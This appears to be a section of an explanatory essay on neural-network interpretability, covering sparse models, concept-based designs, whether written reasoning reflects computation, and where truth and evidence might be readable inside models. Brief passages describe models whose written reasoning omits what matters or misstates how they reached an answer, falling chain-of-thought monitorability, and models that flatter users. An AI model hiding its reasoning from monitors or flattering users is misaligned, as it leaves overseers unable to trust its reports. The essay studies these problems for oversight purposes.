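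The researchers counted only rules that also held on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights had such a rule, compared with 0.4 per cent in an ordinary small model, Pythia-70M. Two of Drori's models allow the fairest comparison because they share the same design and training data. The figures were 9.6 per cent for the sparse one and 1.5 per cent for the dense one. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, so they don't fully explain what it does.

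### Capability and size

In 2019, Chris Olah suggested that more capable networks might have clearer concepts, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account by Evan Hubinger that Olah called fairly accurate. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to interpret. Olah suggested that somewhat larger models are harder because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused versions of them. Stronger models can represent the full concepts, so interpretability should improve again until models reach around human level. Beyond that, he expected concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien to people.

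His example was that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. But the two also differ in design. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) measured how well people could understand individual units in a wider range of image models. It found that larger models, larger datasets, newer designs and newer training methods did not make the units easier to understand.

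The result counts against the idea that developers can wait for networks to become clearer on their own. Olah's conjecture could still be true, because the study measured only single units, and a large network may represent a concept clearly along a direction that involves many units. If larger networks use their extra space to store more features, as the toy models did, each unit could still respond to several features even as the network's concepts become clearer.

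Some evidence on alien concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. McGrath and colleagues (2021), quoted in AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, probed it for a broad range of human chess concepts and showed when and where they appear in the network. A system can therefore exceed human ability and still represent much of what people know. But the researchers looked only for human concepts, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's play depends on concepts that people lack. Gao and colleagues think more capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

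Networks would also be easier to interpret if they all learned the same concepts, because researchers could apply findings from one network to others. Vision models share some features, such as curve detectors. The general and polarity-sensitive truth directions appeared in several families of language models, and sparse and dense models made the same mistake with brackets. But copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their starting values used different attention units for the same task. Models may therefore share prominent concepts more often than the circuits that compute them. Developers have little control over this, but they can check whether a finding holds in several models before relying on it.

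### General rules and memorised cases

A network that has learned a rule is easier to describe than one that has memorised examples. Five frequencies were enough to describe how a network adds any of 12,769 pairs of numbers, whereas a memorised table needs an entry for each pair. Much of what a language model has to learn can't be reduced to a rule. Nothing about the word "Tokyo" implies that the city is in Japan, so even a perfect account of how the model looks up cities would have to include a long list of cities and their countries.

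Developers can sometimes store memorised material separately from the rest of a network. Gao and colleagues added a table to their sparse models that records how likely each token is to come after any given token. The table is large and dense, but anyone can understand what an entry means, and the other weights don't have to store the same information. A database could similarly hold facts for a model to look up, though the model would still have to assess whether an entry was reliable.

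A network trained on a simple task does not necessarily learn a simple rule. Finding the second-largest of ten numbers is easy to program, but ARC could not fully explain the 432 weights of a network that learned to do it. Training finds weights that work, and those weights may combine part of a rule with many small corrections.

### Networks built around named concepts

Developers can also design networks to have readable parts. Tracr goes furthest, by translating a human-written program into a transformer's weights. The resulting transformer is easy to interpret because nobody trained it, but for the same reason it can do only what the programmers already knew how to do. A milder approach changes the function that computes each neuron's output. One such function, the softmax linear unit, increased the share of neurons that seemed to respond to a single concept. Korznikov and colleagues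 warn that this function may hide a neuron's other meanings without removing them.

Other designs have the network score a list of named concepts and use those scores to compute its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) added a concept module to two kinds of language model and trained them with amounts of computation that varied up to 1,000-fold. The largest model, Steerling, has 8 billion parameters. All four of the paper's measures of interpretability improved with more computation, and the module changed the models' rate of improvement by only a small, fixed amount.

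That is encouraging, but even a small change in this rate can matter at scale. In a made-up example, suppose that loss falls in proportion to C^−0.050 without the module and C^−0.049 with it, where C is the amount of computation. After a millionfold increase in computation, the model with the module needs about 33% more computation than the other to reach the same loss. After a billionfold increase, it needs about 50% more.

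If a model must compute every answer from a list of named concepts, it cannot use an idea that nobody has named, such as an unfamiliar principle of chess. If it can also use other information, its answers may depend on things the list omits. Designers therefore have to choose between restricting the model and accepting an incomplete explanation.

### When written reasoning helps

Written reasoning can make a system readable without changing its layers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of dependent steps before it outputs a token. For longer calculations, it can write down intermediate results, which then become input for later tokens. Suppose a problem takes seven steps and a model can do only three per token. It has to write something down after the third and sixth steps, and anyone can read it. A stronger model that can do all seven steps within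 one token might still write them out, but its answer wouldn't need to depend on what it wrote.

One can test whether a model's written steps are part of its computation by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes too. In the coin experiments, the models' answers followed their written counts even when the counts were wrong, so the text was part of the computation. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's hint, its written steps did not show the order in which it had reached the answer.

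This kind of transparency may decrease as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, meaning that someone reading its reasoning can tell less about what it is doing. Monitorability could fall because a model does more steps internally, writes less, or learns to omit what matters from its written reasoning. Developers have some control over all three. For example, they can avoid training a model to make its reasoning look acceptable, since that rewards it for leaving out whatever a reader would object to.

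### Where truth and evidence should be easiest to read

Most of this research concerns other concepts, so we can only infer how it applies to truth and evidence. The toy models suggest that a network will give the most space to features that are common and important. Whether a statement is true matters for much of the text a network processes, which may be why simple probes find it so easily. But whether a figure came from a census or a copied forum post seldom changes the next word. A network might store that information in space shared with many other features, or it might drop it altogether, in which case no method could recover it from the network.

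Developers could change this by often training a model on tasks in which the right answer depends on the quality of a source. Features for the source would then become more common and more important. In the study of biological hypotheses, training with a rule that rewards honest probabilities made one model's reactions to evidence much more accurate, but nobody checked whether the evidence also became easier to read inside the model.

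Model size seems to help more with representing truth than with weighing evidence. The larger LLaMA-2 model had a more unified truth direction, but the largest models in the coin experiments weighed old evidence no better than the smallest. Judging by the bracket circuit, one possible reason is that an attention unit outputs a weighted average of what it attends to, which doesn't preserve the number of items. A network would have to learn another way to work out the count, and doing so improves its predictions of the next toss only slightly.

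A sparse model with a dedicated running total should therefore be one of the easiest places to read the weight of evidence. Developers could train it on a narrow task and use bridges to look for the same total in a dense model. This would work only if the dense model kept one, and the coin experiments suggest that most do not.

A named slot for "true" in the network's design would be hard to train correctly, because developers would have to rely on labels. Where people cannot check the facts, the slot could learn to represent what a person would conclude, as in the example of the chemical store with the stuck camera. A slot for "number of independent sources" would be easier to train, because developers can create documents and know exactly which ones are copied from others.

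Among current models, truth should be easiest to read in a large one that hasn't learned to flatter its users, and evidence in one that has to write down its sources and counts to get the right answer. Both may not be easy to read in the same model, because a more capable model can do more of that work without writing it down.
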